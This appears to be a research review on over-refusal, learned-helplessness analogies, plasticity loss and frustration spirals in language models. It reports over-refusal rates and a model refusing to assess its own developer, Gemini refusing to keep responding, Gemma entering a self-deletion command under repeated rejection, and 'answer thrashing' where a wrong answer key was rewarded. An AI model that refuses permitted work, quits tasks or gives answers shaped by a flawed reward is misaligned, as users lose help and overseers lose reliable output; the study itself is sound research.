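Recent models refuse few harmless requests on older tests but many on some newer ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a group of models that included GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 5. These models refused at most 2.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, an older collection, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder one. Models that take spoken input also over-refuse, and *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports a rate of 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni.

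Some of these refusals do not come from the language model. On one set of harmless requests, a separate filter blocked 17.4% of those sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%, so about three-quarters of what a user would have seen as the model's caution came from the filter. The measured rate also depends on how refusals are counted. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% when a program looked for refusal phrases at the start of each answer, but 20.9% when a judge assessed the answers. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* explains that this model often opens with a refusal and then answers anyway.

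### Do penalties in training cause it?

Rewards can produce a model that refuses too much. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) score a model's answers to harmful requests as 1 minus a measure of how harmful the answer is. A refusal scores close to 1, so a model trained only on harmful requests would do well by refusing everything. To prevent this, Kim and Kumar mix in harmless requests and reward helpful answers to them. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) also adds ambiguous requests and reports that this lowers refusal without making the model less safe.

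A model that refuses everything because its training never rewarded an answer is doing what its reward favored, as the anxious agents did at the highest dose. Its caution could also sustain itself, because if the model almost never answered harmless requests, training would seldom have an answer to reward. Similarly, when a model almost never solves a math problem, training seldom has a correct solution to reward.

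The best controlled evidence comes from OpenAI. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained two versions of a model with the same architecture, the same pretraining and the same amount of safety training. One version learned either to comply or to refuse. The other received the reward

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Under this rule, a flat refusal of a harmless question earns little, because it is safe but of no use to anyone. A partial answer to a risky question can earn more than a refusal.

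The second version was about as safe as the first on harmless and malicious requests and safer on ambiguous ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful. On a scale from 1 to 4, helpfulness rose by more than a full point for malicious requests, where the model now offered safe alternatives, but only slightly for harmless ones. The choice of training therefore affects how much a model withholds, though it mattered least for harmless requests, where over-refusal occurs. Yuan and colleagues also gave the two versions different worked examples before the reward training, so the difference may not come from the reward alone.

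Models can also learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmful requests used in safety training and removed the openly harmful words. For example, a request for a step-by-step guide to stealing a car would be reduced to the request for a step-by-step guide. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to this leftover wording than the ones they accepted were. A model trained to refuse the car theft request might therefore also refuse requests for harmless guides.

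*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces the origin back to pretraining, when models come to treat requests that only seem toxic as similar to requests that are. The two explanations are compatible. Pretraining may determine which requests look alike to the model, and safety training may then teach it to refuse toxic requests, which leads it to refuse similar-looking ones too. Either way, the model refuses requests that don't warrant refusal, which meets the second condition for calling behaviour pathological.

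Al Hasan and Biswas favour post-training as the main cause, because models from the same family refuse at similar rates across generations and sizes. But models in a family often have similar pretraining too, which could also explain the similar rates. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that blaming the training method itself is inaccurate. It says that developers chose a balance between safety and other abilities through the data they collected, and that conspicuous refusals have become less common as developers gained better control over the result.

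None of this shows that over-refusal would persist in a language model after a penalty ended, as avoidance did in Prasad's grid world. Yuan and colleagues trained their two versions separately and did not retrain a model that was already too cautious. A deployed model whose weights no longer change will keep refusing in any case, because it has stopped learning.

### "Learned incapacity"

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* draws its evidence from a single 86-turn conversation in Korean between its author and an unnamed commercial model. The model readily analysed a recruitment start-up's prospects in the Korean market. When the author asked it to judge the company that had made it, it replied that it had no access to internal documents or could not make such judgements. It later conceded that this was inconsistent with how freely it discussed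 other companies.

The contrast suggests that the model could have done more than it did. But assessing a market and judging a company's conduct are different tasks, and the model may have lacked information about its developer's internal policies. Refusals became more frequent as the conversation went on, which the author interprets as a build-up of pressure. But the sensitive questions came mostly in the later turns, so the change of subject could explain the rise. The author also pressed the model about its contradictions and then classified its replies.

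The paper expresses the idea in an equation:

tendency to refuse = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(A − C)))

A is the pressure from safety training, C is the model's competence at the task, and β sets how sharply refusal responds to the gap between A and C. The author measured neither A nor C, and inferred the gap from the same labels the gap is supposed to explain. The author also adjusted the calculation until the predicted probability of turns in which the model described its own role averaged about 0.5, then interpreted values near 0.5 as a sign that the model was in transition between states. The equation therefore provides no evidence beyond the conversation itself.

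The comparison with learned helplessness is also misleading. If training did cause these refusals, "learned avoidance" would be a better name, because the model earns reward by refusing, whereas the yoked dogs could do nothing about their shocks. The model is more like a dog that jumps the barrier before each shock is due and so never discovers that the shocks have stopped.

An outsider can find out whether a refusal is selective without seeing how the developer trained the model. The simplest way is to ask the same question about several companies, changing only the name, in many new conversations. The conversations should be new because an earlier refusal in the same conversation may make the model more likely to refuse again.

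The answers would not show what caused the refusals. Penalties in training could produce selective refusals, but so could worked examples of refusing, hidden developer instructions at the start of each conversation, or a separate filter. The model's explanations do not settle the question, because the model has no record of its training to consult and was often responding to theories the author had suggested. The author says they are not making a causal claim about training, although the word "learned" implies one. A researcher with copies of the model saved before and after reward training could at least see whether the refusals were already present before it.

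## Does training with uncontrollable rewards leave a lasting mark?

An agent can learn about its actions from failure and punishment, but not from rewards that arrive whatever it does. In the original account of the helpless dogs, the harm came from the yoked dogs learning that acting made no difference. If an artificial agent can learn the same thing, the effect should outlast the uncontrollable rewards and carry over to a new task. Schulz looked for such an effect in a small language model and found a lasting difference, but it was mostly a gain for the copies that had control over their rewards.

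The measure was plasticity, the speed at which a trained network learns from further training.

### A yoked game for two copies

Schulz used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, and trained only 37.7 million of its weights. Brief preparatory training taught the model to answer B and then A in a two-turn button game. Schulz then trained pairs of identical copies for 64 updates, with eight games per update.

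The copy with control received a reward of 1 in 90% of games when it answered B then A, and in 10% when it gave any other answer. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies lost 0.2 for opening with B, a penalty that stood for the effort of pressing the panel in the dog experiment. Every update also included some practice on a second game, which was the same for all copies and had A then B as the right answer.

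The copies with control had good reason to accept the loss, because answering B then A earned them 0.7 on average, while opening with A earned them 0.1. They gave the winning answer in 4,039 of 4,096 games, so rewards arrived in about 89% of games. A yoked copy could collect these rewards without any loss by opening with A. The yoked copies came to answer A twice in most games and earned at least 0.80 per game on average, more than their twins' average of about 0.69. Because the yoked copies mostly received rewards they did not have to work for, the experiment tests uncontrollable reward rather than uncontrollable punishment, such as the shocks that the yoked dogs could not stop.

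Using two copies of a model also avoids a bias in the animal design. The shocks end when the dog with control presses, and because dogs differ, the timing suits that dog's behaviour better than its partner's. Testing more pairs does not remove this bias. Two copies of a model start out identical, so only chance and the experiment itself can make them differ.

To isolate lasting effects, Schulz cleared the prompt after the 64 updates and kept only each copy's weights. Schulz also reset the training program's running averages of past updates, which can affect the next ones. Schulz then put the weights on a common scale, because networks that give identical answers can train at different speeds if their weights differ in scale.

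### A gain from control, little loss without it

The new task was another two-turn game with the answers X and Y. Schulz trained each copy on each of the four possible answer sequences, in separate runs of 32 updates. He averaged the copy's expected reward, net of losses, across six points in training and subtracted the starting value, so a higher starting reward did not count as learning.

The copies with control gained 4.02 percentage points more than their yoked twins, where one percentage point is 0.01 of a reward, and the difference was positive in all eight pairs. It was largest, at 5.39 points, when the sequence to learn matched the one they had practised, which practice alone could explain. But it also appeared for the two sequences that repeat one answer, which had never been the winning ones. On these, the copies with control began 2.36 and 0.88 points behind in the probability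 of the right sequence, but four updates later they were 9.66 and 12.21 points ahead. After 16 updates both kinds of copy were close to the maximum, so control affected how fast they learned but not their final performance.

The advantage also appeared with eight newly trained starting models (3.02 points) and with four starting versions of a model about three times as large (3.90 points). But with the eight new models, there was no clear advantage in learning the reversed sequence, which every copy had kept practising in the second game.

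A gap between twins could mean that control helped one copy or that its absence harmed the other. To tell these apart, Schulz added reference copies, which practised the second game but learned nothing from rewards:

| Comparison | Difference in gain, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control against yoked | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 |
| Control against reference | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
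| Yoked against reference | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |

The yoked copies did not learn measurably more slowly than copies that had never received uncontrollable rewards, and the interval includes deficits of at most 0.22 points. Nearly all of the gap between the yoked copies and the copies with control came from gains by the copies with control.

The gain did not depend entirely on the rewards. The copies with control had practised one answer almost without interruption, while their twins had not. Schulz trained further copies on the same sequence of answers that the copies with control had given, but without the rewards. These gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, close to the 3.81 gained with control. Control may therefore have helped in this experiment mainly by leading a copy to repeat one answer.

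### The same answers with different rewards

To give both copies the same practice, Schulz wrote all the answers in advance. In each of 16 new pairs, both copies trained on the same answers in the same order, with no penalty for opening with B. In every update, two of the eight games had the answer B then A, and two games earned a reward of 1. One copy always received the rewards for the two games with B then A, while the other received them for two games drawn at random.

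Each game's score in an update is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven. A rewarded game scores 1 − 1/7, or about +0.86, and becomes more probable, while an unrewarded one scores 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29, and becomes less probable. In the copy with control, B then A scores +0.86 every time. In its twin, any game scores +0.86 with probability 1/4 and −0.29 with probability 3/4, which averages to zero. Both copies undergo updates of similar form, but the twin's updates largely cancel out.

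The copies then learned a less similar task, with three answers in a row, three options for each, and a new prompt format. This time they trained on the correct sequence instead of being rewarded for finding it. Over the first eight updates, the copies whose earlier rewards had depended on their answers gained 8.67 percentage points more in the probability of the full sequence, and they did better in all 16 pairs. They also started 2.92 points higher. The 8.67-point difference excludes that lead, but a higher start can still affect how quickly a probability rises.

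"Control" here doesn't require the model to choose, since neither copy chose its answers. Schulz leaves open whether the benefit requires rewards that depend on the answers, or only training that keeps pushing in one direction. Results from the copies that replayed their partners' answers favour the second, simpler explanation, because those copies had no rewards to control and still got most of the benefit. An experiment that pushed a copy consistently towards one answer, with rewards unrelated to what it did, would help decide between the two explanations.

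### How a training step moves the answers

Two models can give the same answers but respond differently to the same training. Suppose two copies of a model each give the right answer 25% of the time, and the same training step raises one to 30% and the other to 27%. A test given before the step would not show this difference.

Schulz separated a copy's current answers from its response to training by building a simplified stand-in for each copy. The stand-in consists of the copy's starting answers and its *Jacobian*, a table of how much each possible answer would shift if each weight changed slightly. For small weight changes, these two parts are enough to predict how training will proceed, without training the copy itself.

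With each copy's own Jacobian, the stand-ins predicted advantages of 3.08 to 5.39 percentage points across the four sequences, and the real advantages were 3.27 to 5.39. Schulz had saved the predictions before training the copies on the new task. When both twins had the same Jacobian but kept their own starting answers, the predicted advantage fell to between −1.44 and 0.38 points. Swapping the twins' Jacobians reversed the predicted advantage. The earlier training had therefore made it easier for further training to change the answers of the copies with control, regardless of their starting answers.

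The analysis covers only the experiment in which the copies chose their own answers. It shows where the advantage lies but doesn't explain how reward training produces it. Still, the result means that a developer who picks a model for further training by its test scores may pick the slower learner.

### Did the yoked copies become helpless?

The yoked copies did not meet the conditions for pathological behaviour. Any effects of their earlier training that carried over to the new task did not leave them measurably worse off than reference copies without that training. Their habit of opening with A was the best response available to them for as long as it lasted.

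The pattern also differs from the one in dogs, where yoked dogs did much worse than dogs that had received no shocks, and dogs with control only matched the unshocked dogs. Here the yoked copies roughly matched the reference copies, and the copies with control did better than both. As in the revised account of helplessness, the important learning takes place in the subject that has control. But in that account an animal learns to suppress a built-in reaction to stress, and the copies have no such reaction. Schulz therefore treats the gain as a separate effect of control and notes that nobody knows whether animals show it too.

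The tests could not have revealed one important kind of helplessness, in which a dog never jumps and so never discovers that jumping works. In the two-turn test, each update used the exact average reward calculated from all four answers, so a copy did not have to try an answer to learn its reward. In the three-turn test, the training supplied the right answer. Reluctance to explore would therefore not have held back a yoked copy's learning in either test.

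The evidence also comes from small models, very simple games and only 64 updates. Longer exposure to rewards that follow no rule might do more harm. Schulz and Scheuber rate the result as untested against one alternative explanation because nobody ran a "told copy", which is an untrained model that only reads the training history.

### Would a noisy grader slow later learning?

Rewards in real post-training often depend only loosely on a model's answers. A judge model may score the same answer differently on two readings, a software test may fail for reasons unrelated to the code, and a user's rating may reflect their mood. Schulz suggests that the less closely rewards depend on answers, the less the training will speed up whatever the model learns next. If so, a noisy grader would do damage that its developers could not see in the current task. This hypothesis is untested, because Schulz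 compared only rewards that always depended on the answers with rewards that never did. The proposed test is to reassign rewards at random for a growing share of prompts in a real training run and measure whether later learning slows.

There is better evidence about the task in hand. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a grader by one number:

J = (share of correct answers it accepts) − (share of wrong answers it accepts)

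A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that accepts answers at random has a J of 0. In the two-turn game, the reward rule had a J of 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1) for copies with control and about 0 for the yoked copies. Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs under artificial noise. Its accuracy rose when J was above 0 and fell when J was below 0. Their theory predicts that when J is above 0, noise slows learning but does not lower the model's eventual accuracy. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with this prediction.

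Neither finding settles the hypothesis, since a grader might slow the model only a little on the current task and still leave it slower on the next one. Random rewards can also improve a model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a case in which they improved a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for accurate rewards, though other model families did not benefit in this way. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests this happens because the prompt already draws some useful behaviour from the model, and some of the random updates happen to strengthen it. If so, the effect of rewards unrelated to the answers depends partly on what the model could do beforehand, so a test of the noisy-grader hypothesis would need several starting models.

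### Networks that stop learning

In other experiments, training has clearly done lasting harm to a network's ability to learn, but the cause was long or lopsided training, not a lack of control.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. One agent collected 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them, and then continued with normal training. It still had not recovered after almost a million new steps. The researchers call this the *primacy bias*, a tendency to learn so much from early experience that later learning suffers.

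An agent that behaves badly also collects bad data, which can keep its performance poor. For example, an agent that avoids a corridor never learns that the corridor has become safe. To test whether bad data explained the failure of an agent that updated too often on its stored experience, Nikishin and colleagues gave its data to a fresh agent. The fresh agent learned quickly, so the failing agent had the information it needed but could not use it.

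As a remedy, they periodically reset the last layers of the network, or sometimes the whole network, while keeping the stored experience. Performance dropped after each reset but soon recovered, often to a higher level. On a set of simulated movement tasks, resets raised one standard agent's summary score from 501 to 656. They didn't help much on tasks where early experience had done no harm.

A network can also decline gradually. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave image-recognition networks thousands of equally difficult tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear network or worse. A simulated ant that earned reward for moving forward showed a similar decline, even though its environment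 and reward stayed the same. Its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode.

Most of the units in the ant's network had become dormant, or hardly ever active, which could look like giving up to someone watching only the ant. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline with *continual backpropagation*, which keeps replacing a few of the least-used units with new random ones. A new unit starts with no influence on the network's output, so it doesn't disrupt what the network has already learned. In one experiment, the method replaced one of the 512 units in the network's last layer about every 200 updates.

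Keeping weights small also helped, either through a penalty on large weights or through Shrink and Perturb, which adds small random changes as well. The strength of the penalty matters, because in the ant it made the weights so small that the agent could not commit to a good way of walking. Chalmers and colleagues had used a similar shrinking of weights to produce depression-like behaviour.

Dormant units are not the whole explanation. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) regularly paused an agent's training and gave a copy of its network 2,000 steps to learn a set of arbitrary new outputs. Copies made later in training learned more slowly but did not level off at worse performance. They also compared 128 agents and found that inactive units, large weights and other suspected causes were associated with lower plasticity in some tasks and higher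 plasticity in others. They concluded that none of these could be the general cause.

They favour an explanation based on the *loss landscape*, the way a network's error changes as its weights change. Training can make this landscape steeper and more uneven, so that a step that reduces the error on one example increases it on another. Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals within each layer on a steady scale, gave some of the largest improvements in their tests. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made the loss of plasticity worse in their own tests, so a remedy that works for one network and task may not work for another.

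### Plasticity in language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) studied this question in language models in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained eight models of different sizes on eight languages in rotation. After each round, they measured how efficiently a copy of each model learned Vietnamese, which was not among the eight. At first, the extra training helped most of the larger models learn it. Eventually every model got worse at learning it, the smallest after the first round and one with 83 million parameters after the seventh.

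The fitted curve suggests that doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The curve predicts that a model with a billion parameters will show the first signs of decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens of training. The changes were small, often about 1%, and the researchers found no single internal cause.

Plasticity can decline without an abrupt switch of task. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also saw it fall in three small models that trained on all eight languages at once. But *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that earlier experiments relied on unrealistically sudden changes, and finds that plasticity falls less when the changes are gradual. The effect can also be slight when training is shorter. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters was trained on mathematics,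 programming and question answering in turn, and the later tasks became only mildly harder to learn.

The order of post-training can matter more. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained on two passes through a set of worked examples with one trained on 32 passes. The model trained on 32 passes scored slightly higher on a mathematics test before reward training, 15.8% against 15.2%, but improved much less from rewards. It gave such high probability to one next word at each step that it rarely produced alternatives for the rewards to reinforce. Liu and colleagues restored some of its ability to improve by averaging its weights with those of the original model and resetting the units most responsible for its overconfidence.

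A model can also lose its ability to learn a new task when its rewards do depend on its answers. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) rewarded an eight-billion-parameter model for correct answers in mathematics, then trained it to check claims against several sources. Its accuracy on the new task fell to about zero within 40 updates and stayed there, although the same model could learn the task without the mathematics training. When the model was trained on physics instead of mathematics, it did learn the new task and reached 19.9% accuracy.

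This result is the opposite of Schulz's, where a short period of rewards that depended on the answers sped up later learning. The two studies differ in model size, task and length of training, so they do not contradict each other. But they show that control over rewards is only one influence on plasticity, and that long enough specialisation can outweigh it. The flat line at zero may also have a simpler cause than damaged weights. If nearly every attempt fails, a method that learns by comparing attempts has nothing to learn from.

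Tiwari and colleagues preserved more plasticity by storing part of what the model learned in its prompt. A second program rewrote the prompt's instructions based on the model's mistakes, so reward training had to change the weights less. After training on mathematics this way, the model learned the new task almost as well as one without the earlier training.

### A lost ability is not a belief about control

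A helpless dog and a network that has lost plasticity both fail to learn something that others in their position can learn. Schulz and Scheuber separate the two cases by distinguishing an ability, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. The dog could jump the barrier but usually did not, whereas the primed agents of Nikishin and colleagues had lost an ability.

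Lost plasticity is not a belief that actions are useless. It occurs in networks that label pictures or predict text, which take no actions and receive no rewards. It also appeared in the simulated ant, whose rewards depended on its movements throughout. A network that has lost plasticity learns more slowly even when it receives the correct output directly, as in the test by Lyle and colleagues. The remedies also differ, since helpless dogs recovered when experimenters made them experience an escape that worked, while new random units restore a network's ability to learn without giving it any evidence about what its actions achieve.

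For the same reason, the yoked copies provide only limited evidence about belief. The three-turn test offered correct answers to copy but no rewards to control, and the copies with a history of control still learned faster. Expecting their actions to bring rewards would not obviously help them copy answers. Their advantage looks more like an improved ability to learn than confidence in their own actions, so a test for learned helplessness in such models would have to measure what they choose to try as well as how fast they learn.

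## Why do some language models spiral or repeat themselves after failure?

Loss of plasticity becomes apparent only when training resumes. Other problems appear within a single conversation, while the model's weights stay the same. After a user rejects several answers in a row, a model's output may include harsh self-criticism and a statement that it is giving up. A coding agent may send the same faulty command again, and a model working on a math problem may alternate between two answers.

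There are three main explanations. The model may be copying text already in the conversation. It may be playing a character learned from human writing, in which people who keep failing often despair. Or its training rewards may have left a tendency in the weights that failure triggers. More than one explanation may apply to the same behaviour.

### Rejecting every answer

In its main tests, *Gemma Needs Help* gave models a task and then rejected whatever they answered. The tasks were number puzzles with no solution, questions of fact or opinion, and requests that real users had sent to a chatbot. Usually the model was told only that its answer was wrong and that it should try again, but some rejections were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic. Conversations lasted three, five or eight turns, and each of the nine models wrote 4,000 replies.

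A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. A mild apology scored 1 or 2. Scores of 5 or more counted as high frustration, and 9 or 10 meant a breakdown into capitals, broken sentences and rows of sad faces. GPT-5 mini also scored 260 of the replies, and 78% of its scores were within a point of Claude's.

Gemma 3 27B reacted most strongly. Its average score rose from 1.5 at the first turn to 5.5 at the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations showed high frustration, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's rate averaged 35% across all the kinds of conversation. Google's Gemini models criticised themselves too, but stayed coherent. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes refused to continue and said it would no longer respond to messages saying "wrong".

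Failure alone doesn't produce these spirals. When the researchers replaced the rejections with a plain "Ok", Gemma showed almost no frustration, even on the puzzles it had not solved.

Giving up on an unsolvable puzzle is also the right decision. One of Gemma's highly frustrated replies concluded that the puzzle had no solution, and a calm copy of the model could not have done better. The tests mostly brought out self-criticism, and Soligo and colleagues saw only the beginnings of a change in what models do. The spirals therefore show a change of tone more clearly than a loss of reward.

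### Before and after post-training

To find out where the tendency arises, Soligo and colleagues compared post-trained models with their base models, which had learned only to predict text. They used Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI. Base models do not reliably hold conversations, so the researchers gave each model the opening of a reply and let it write the rest.

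The openings came from 20 highly frustrated replies by Gemma. Some ended after 20 tokens, before any emotional language, and others where it began. Claude reworded them so that the other models would not simply continue Gemma's style. Each model then wrote 50 continuations of every opening.

The base models behaved similarly. On the number puzzles, none had an average frustration score above 1.5. On the other questions, where the openings were already emotional, OLMo's base model showed high frustration in 14% of continuations, Gemma's in 8% and Qwen's in 5%. Post-training raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. From neutral openings, post-trained Gemma became highly frustrated in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and none for post-trained Qwen or OLMo.

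This comparison points to post-training because the two versions of each model share the same pretraining. The evidence is limited, since all the openings came from one model and the neutral ones came from only ten conversations. The difference between 6% and 2% is also much smaller than the difference between model families after eight rejections, although nobody rejected the continuations in this comparison.

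The comparison does not show that rewards caused the difference, because rewards are only one part of post-training. Gemma could have learned abject apologies by imitating worked examples, or rewards could have directly strengthened contrition if human raters or a judge model preferred contrite replies. Soligo and colleagues could not tell these possibilities apart because they lacked details of Google's training and copies of the model saved between stages. They suggest studying OLMo to find out which part of its training reduces distress.

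In its *System Card* (2026), a report on its tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (two configurations of one model), Anthropic says that frustration and anxiety were high early in post-training and then declined. The model was also getting better at its tasks, so it probably had fewer failures to react to, and the decline doesn't necessarily mean that training discouraged frustration. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, tended towards long, anxious uncertainty. This model was more prone to sudden outbursts, often with swearing, and Anthropic is unsure of the root cause.

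Strong reactions are rare in ordinary use. In a sample of 40,000 conversations on Anthropic's chat service, 2.1% showed negative emotion, overwhelmingly after the model had failed at something. The figure was about 1.4% in a sample of the same size from its coding tool. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also traces negative emotion in use almost entirely to failed tasks, and reports slightly less distress during post-training than in other recent models.

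### Twenty rejections and a way out

Shah, supervised by David Africa, extended the conversations with Gemma 3 27B to 20 turns. Some of them included an instruction that the model could enter a command to delete itself if it became too frustrated. By turn 20, Gemma had entered the command in 49% of conversations about mathematics puzzles and 36% of those that began with ordinary user requests. It almost never entered the command when the user accepted its answers instead.

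The instructions named frustration as a reason for deletion, so these figures do not show that Gemma would look for a way out unprompted. But the suggestion had little effect in conversations where Gemma's answers were accepted. Late in the conversations where its answers were rejected, Gemma often stopped writing in the first person, called itself "this unit" and treated deletion as a procedure. Shah interprets this as a change of character as well as a rise in distress.

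Gemma showed no more frustration after insults than after neutral rejections. Encouraging rejections, which praised the effort but still said the answer was wrong, cut self-deletion on the mathematics puzzles to about a quarter. But among conversations that lasted to turn 20, Gemma showed more frustration on average after encouraging rejections than after neutral ones. Shah suggests that encouragement holds frustration back until it breaks out more violently. A simpler explanation is that fewer of the conversations in which Gemma showed frustration ended in deletion, so more of them remained to raise the average.

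To test whether Gemma was copying its own earlier frustration, Shah took conversations that had reached a score of 6 or more and rewrote all of Gemma's replies in a calm tone. The rejections then resumed, and high frustration returned within five to seven turns. Shah concludes that Gemma produces the frustration anew whenever a user keeps rejecting its answers, rather than copying it from earlier in the conversation.

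That conclusion is only partly right. In the original experiments, Gemma also took roughly five to seven turns to reach the same level from a fresh start, so the calm history may have reset the frustration without removing its cause, the rejections. Earlier replies do matter, because frustration fell substantially when the original researchers replaced them with a note saying they had been omitted.

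Copying becomes more important once a spiral is under way. Soligo and colleagues had models continue extremely frustrated replies from near the end, and none recovered consistently. Even for a version of Gemma that almost never started spirals after preference training, 38% of continuations were still highly frustrated.

### A newer Gemma that barely spirals

Dhoot and Shah tried the same methods on Gemma 4 and largely failed to provoke it. Its frustration still rose with each rejection, slightly more than in other companies' models but far less than in Gemma 3. It never used the command to delete itself.

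The researchers also replaced Gemma 4's first six replies with more frustrated versions. Gemma 3 had continued at the level of frustration inserted into its history, but Gemma 4's frustration scores dropped sharply as soon as it wrote its own replies. On mathematics puzzles, the scores stayed above their usual level but below 5. So a model can have frustrated text in its history without continuing in that tone.

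One possible reason is that Gemma 4 stays in its assistant role more consistently. Dhoot and Shah measured activity along the "assistant axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual assistant character. Over 20 turns of rejection, Gemma 4's activity stayed closer than Gemma 3's to that seen in a neutral conversation about coding. This fits the idea that Gemma 3 shifts into another character, but the shift could be a result of the frustration rather than its cause.

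Gemma 4 writes out its reasoning before it replies. As its replies became more frustrated, its reasoning stayed detached and analytical. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, frustration in the reasoning and in the replies rose together. The margins of error were wide, but if the result holds, some of Gemma 4's remaining frustration may be a way of addressing a displeased user rather than a state present throughout its work. Dhoot and Shah do not know what changed between the two generations.

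### A failed command that invites repetition

Language models can also get stuck without any emotional language. When an agent's command fails, the surrounding software usually adds the command and the error message to the conversation and asks the model to continue. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that this record made all six small models tested more likely to repeat the failed command.

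Gumaan defined the *corrective gain* of a failure record as

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

Here a is the failed command, C is the conversation before it, and o is the error message. The first term is the model's log-probability of writing the command before the failure, and the second is its log-probability of writing it again once the conversation contains the failure. If the record of the failure works as intended, the command becomes less probable and G is positive.

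In the main test, models called tools in a simulated office to find contacts or create calendar events. G averaged −17.38 per command, or about −1.03 per token, so each token of the failed command became about 2.8 times as probable. For a more familiar measure, Gumaan compared the failed command with three alternatives, one of them correct. The table's last column gives the share of cases in which a model that always picks its most probable next token would repeat the failed command exactly.

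| Model | Probability of the failed command before failure | After failure | Exact repeats after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 14% | 88% | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 12% | 75% | 41% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | 48% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1% | 60% | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1% | 25% | 0% |

On average, the probability rose from 6% to 54%. Before the failure, none of the models would have written the command exactly.

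A model might repeat a failed command because it misunderstands the error message or because the command is now in its context to copy. Gumaan separated these causes by replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the command had worked. The neutral version produced 83% of the increase in the failed command's probability. Adding the error message raised the probability slightly further, perhaps because the message repeated the tool's name and inputs.

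In a second test, three of the models repaired short Python programs and saw real error messages. These messages did make the faulty program slightly less probable, so the models were getting some information from them, but the effect of the wording was typically about 61 times as large.

These results suggest changing the software around the model. Gumaan compared several versions with the standard one:

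| What the software does after a failed command | Effect on repetition |
|---|---|
| Keeps the command and tells the model not to repeat it | No reduction |
| Replaces the command with a short description of the error | Removes 76% of the increase and nearly all exact repeats |
| Blocks the model from writing the failed command again | Makes exact repeats impossible, though the model can still reword the command |
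| Deletes the failed attempt and asks again | Makes exact repeats 2.6 times as frequent |

Deleting the failed attempt does not work because it restores the conversation that led to the mistake, and a model that always picks the most probable token will make the same mistake again. The conversation has to change after a failure, but the failed command should not be added to it.

The largest of these models has 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that power most commercial agents. Within each family, larger models were less affected. A line fitted to the results reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, so Gumaan advises against relying on it. The experimenter wrote the failing commands, so every model faced the same test, but the mistakes were not the models' own.

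Repeating a failed command meets the definition of a rumination-like loop when the error message stays the same, because the model gets no new information and tries nothing new. It is also the opposite of helplessness, because the model keeps acting. Unlike the agent with the broken button, the model is not being trained, so the failure is added to the text it continues from.

### Answer thrashing

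Rewards have a clearer role in a loop that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls "answer thrashing". In one training episode, the model was calculating the area of a triangle and repeatedly worked out the correct answer, 24, but then wrote 48. It flagged the error each time, wrote in capitals that it had repeated it, and suggested that a demon had possessed it. Its final answer was 48.

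The answer key for this problem was wrong, so training had rewarded the model more for answering 48. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with incorrect keys. Its researchers traced the model's "48" to internal activity that already favoured this answer while the model was reading the question. The model had apparently memorised 48 but could also work out 24, so its memory and reasoning kept producing different answers.

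Rewards could create this conflict. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, seven ending in 24 and one in 48, and the reward is 1 for 48 and 0 for 24. GRPO's group comparison gives the attempt ending in 48 an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If the reward depends only on the final answer, an attempt that calculates 24 and then writes 48 gets the same reward as one that reasons its way to 48. Training can therefore strengthen the wrong answer without changing the reasoning that contradicts it.

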